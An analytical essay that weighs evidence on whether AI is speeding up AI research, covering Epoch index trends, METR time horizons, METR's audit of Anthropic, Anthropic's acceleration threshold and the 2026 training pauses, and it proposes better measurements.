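The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Its later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the score rose by about 16 points a year.

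The index bent upwards once, in 2024, and has been close to a straight line since. AI doing AI research probably didn't cause that bend. According to Anthropic, the amount of code its engineers merged was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when the company's model Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste.

Ordinary growth in inputs is enough to explain the slope after the bend. If compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute doubles about 3.6 times a year. At Cunningham and colleagues' 4.5 points per doubling of software efficiency, and the same for compute, the index should rise by 16 points a year. This check is loose, because the 4.5 points come from the same index and some of the threefold gain in software may already be due to AI. But it makes a rapidly strengthening feedback loop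 unlikely so far.

Companies also have unreleased models, which charts of public models leave out. If AI is speeding up research inside a company, the effect should appear first in its internal models.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

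That looks like a clear acceleration, but the later part of the series is hard to interpret. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20 percent. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20 percent cut equals about a month of progress. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated the same month, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Later estimates from other groups put the doubling time at about four months. The series therefore can't show whether growth sped up again in the middle of 2026, when AI began to do a large share of the research at Anthropic.

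Longer tasks would solve the problem with the ceiling, but not a problem with the unit, the time horizon. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure how reliable a machine is, and notes that it can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening.

Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If that chance is 0.4 percent, the model has a 50 percent time horizon of 2.9 hours. Now let the chance fall by 0.1 percentage points a year. The horizon rises to 3.9 hours after one year, 5.8 hours after two and 11.6 hours after three, and it becomes infinite after four. A chart of time horizons would show an explosion with a vertical asymptote in the fourth year, even though the error rate fell to zero in a straight line.

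Even then, the model would be perfectly reliable only at the kinds of task in the test. It could still be bad at learning on the job or thinking of something new, and another system might do the same tasks with far less compute. An accelerating time horizon is real progress, but weak evidence that AI research is accelerating in the same way.

### How much of the research AI does

A feedback loop needs AI to do AI research, so the extent of automation is a more direct measure than test scores. Claude led 26 percent of research and development at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

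The implied speed-up could be small. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one step after another, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with the work that people lead, and the 26 percent figure doesn't include that help.

Extrapolating the share of work that AI leads is risky as well. If the ratio of AI-led work to other work kept growing at the same rate, AI would lead about 92 percent by February 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes a slower extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly near by the end of that year. Both forecasts use the same company's figures, but they differ by several months because a few early points on an S-shaped curve don't determine the rest of it.

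Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

The METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for research, in a post that some of his colleagues disagree with. A reply to the post includes a limiting case. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and no code is useful without that work. Then even instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise means that the other work limits output less than this, or that much of the new code is worth little. A participant in the discussion described something like the second case, in which easier coding lets people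 test more product ideas but they find good ones about as often as before.

Staff surveys can also be unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on an employee survey to argue that the risk was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because its sample was small, its questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

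The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. According to GovAI, the company reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. That same month, Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Flat results are evidence against feedback that has been strengthening for some time. They are weaker evidence about the near future, because if a task counts only when the model completes all of it, the score can stay flat while the model improves at every step except the last.

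### METR's audit of Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from inside one company, Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

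METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi quotes these findings and METR's statement that it is "confident" that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

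That last finding makes the audit more informative than any public series, because it addresses the most obvious way spending can be mistaken for feedback. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

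The index result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its earlier progress may have been unusually slow. For example, if the industry's best models improve by 15 points a year and Anthropic goes from 9 points a year to 18, Anthropic's pace has doubled but is only 1.2 times the industry's.

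Ord has a different objection, which Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Ord's reading resembles a released overhang followed by a smaller increase in pace. Suppose a score normally rises by 10 points a year, and one very large model adds an extra 6. The score rises by 16 points that year, which looks like a 1.6-fold acceleration, but the following year it rises by 10 again. We can tell a jump from a lasting change by looking at later models. Thezvi concedes that the released models alone would fit a jump at Mythos with no other change, but argues that Anthropic's newer, unreleased models rule this out.

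Rodriguez also gives a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic didn't redact. He may well be right, but readers would have to trust evidence they can't see. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff disagreed about how to combine the evidence.

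Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. He also said that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

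Both sides of the audit had interests that could have biased it, though not all in the same direction. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress attracts investors, but its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but does accept free use of the companies' models.

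The scores are also limited because almost all of them come from tasks that a computer can grade. AI's progress on messier work might have sped up less. It might also have sped up more, because Rodriguez reports that AI's scores on mathematics tests have hardly accelerated while AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### What a doubled pace would require

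If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Better software is only one source of progress, and growth in compute hasn't sped up. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. At twice the pace, effective compute would grow 24 × 24 = 576-fold a year. If compute still grew fourfold, software efficiency would have to grow 144-fold. Measured in doublings per year, that is about 2.8 times the old pace of software progress, which is within Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3.

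If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, output rises only with the square root of labour, so the speed-up in output has to be squared to get the speed-up in labour. Allowing for some uncertainty about the first step, Cotra gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so by now the speed-up might have to be about 10 times. Cotra stresses that this is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which is worth far more than giving each of them nine extra colleagues.

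Staff report something similar. In informal polls and interviews, those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what employees had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because METR had already explained why such self-reports are unreliable. If the true gain were only twofold, the same calculation would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. METR's central estimate and the self-reports are therefore probably either both right or both wrong, unless labour matters much more than Cotra assumes.

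The next year will be a better test. The pace will stay doubled only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In this example, effort has to grow 144-fold a year, as fast as software, if r is 1, and 14-fold a year if r is 1.89, the highest of the recent estimates. METR says that a large acceleration would be surprising for this reason. If the pace stays doubled through 2027 without faster growth in compute, either r is well above 1 or AI's contribution to research is growing extremely quickly. If the pace falls back, the acceleration of 2026 was closer to a one-off gain.

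The pace of progress can double while the loop is still below its threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' figure for k is 0.56, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. In the model of a pile with spontaneous fission, a k of 0.56 already makes progress 2.3 times as fast, so their verdict is compatible with METR's finding.

A speed-up that keeps increasing would distinguish the explosive case from these accounts. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, but readers can't judge how strong those signs are. It also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. This bears on whether limited compute for experiments would stop the loop, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle from public data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, and METR changed its view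 of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

### Anthropic's threshold

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, meeting it requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and that the acceleration plausibly come from automation rather than from compute or other inputs.

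In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

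Both statements can be true, because 1.97 is less than 2. But the measurement's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show whether the company is above or below 2, and nothing special happens to the feedback loop at exactly that pace. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that a later filing says the company has now crossed it, based on the current pace and the company's expectations for its next models.

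The threshold is a useful trigger for stronger security and monitoring. It adds little evidence about an explosion beyond METR's audit, because a company could cross it with a single lasting increase in pace.

### Were the 2026 pauses followed by catch-up growth?

If a released overhang drives progress, growth should be unusually fast after a pause in training. Several pauses took place in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, which would last until it was confident in additional safeguards.

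The two-week pause in August was too short to be a useful test. If the compute available for training grows fourfold a year, it grows about 5.5 percent in two weeks. If the Epoch index normally rises by 15 points a year, it rises about 0.6 points in that time. Two editions of Epoch AI's tables differ by 0.4 points on a single model's score, so even a complete catch-up would be almost impossible to see. A six-month pause would be much more informative, because it would leave a twofold gap in compute and a gap of about 7 points on the index.

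The pauses also left much of the process running. AI Impacts points out that a company that stops deploying models but keeps training them still learns how to build better ones. So does a company that pauses one kind of training and continues others. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, so its partial pause didn't stop it from producing new models.

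AI Impacts suggests a thought experiment that addresses the same question without a pause. It asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018. If it would have been only a little weaker, compute was the main thing missing, and a developer who resumed after a long pause could catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, most of the progress came from methods that developers learned along the way, which they would also have to learn after a pause.

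The broader pause that OpenAI announced in September could show which answer is closer to the truth, but only if it lasted for months and the company published scores for the models it trained before and after.

### Measurements that would help

Companies could report how long each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recommends that governments consider requiring this, especially for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data) and for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If rounds are getting shorter, progress can speed up even when each round brings the same gain.

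The dates on which models finish training aren't enough to work out how long each round of improvement takes. If each training run takes three months and a new one starts every month, a model finishes every month, but the first full run that can use what researchers learn from it finishes three months later. Anthropic's three models arrived one or two months apart, which could mean short rounds or several overlapping long ones.

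Measuring progress at fixed compute would be even more useful. Every quarter, a company could train a model with the same amount of compute and the best methods it has, and publish how much the model's score changed from the previous quarter. Growth in the size of training runs would then not affect the result. Gains of 2, 2 and 2 points would be evidence of steady progress in software, gains of 2, 3 and 4.5 would be evidence of feedback, and gains of 6, 1 and 0 would be evidence that the company had used up a gap.

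Such a series would still mix AI's contribution with that of extra staff and extra experiments. To separate them, the company would also have to publish its numbers of staff and experiments, or at least their growth rates. GovAI asks for much of this, including the extent of automation, the pace of progress and how companies divide their research spending.

The tests also need work. A time-horizon suite with tasks that take people weeks could show whether the trend bent again in 2026. Some of those tasks should be messy, with no checkable answer, and graded by people, because the audit leaves open whether progress on such tasks has sped up. In May, METR recommended larger samples and finer answer options for staff surveys. Asking the same people the same questions every few months would also help.

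McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. The quarterly gain at fixed compute would be a good figure to include, because outsiders could use it to see whether progress is still accelerating. It would reveal very little about the methods behind that progress, which the company said its redactions were meant to protect.
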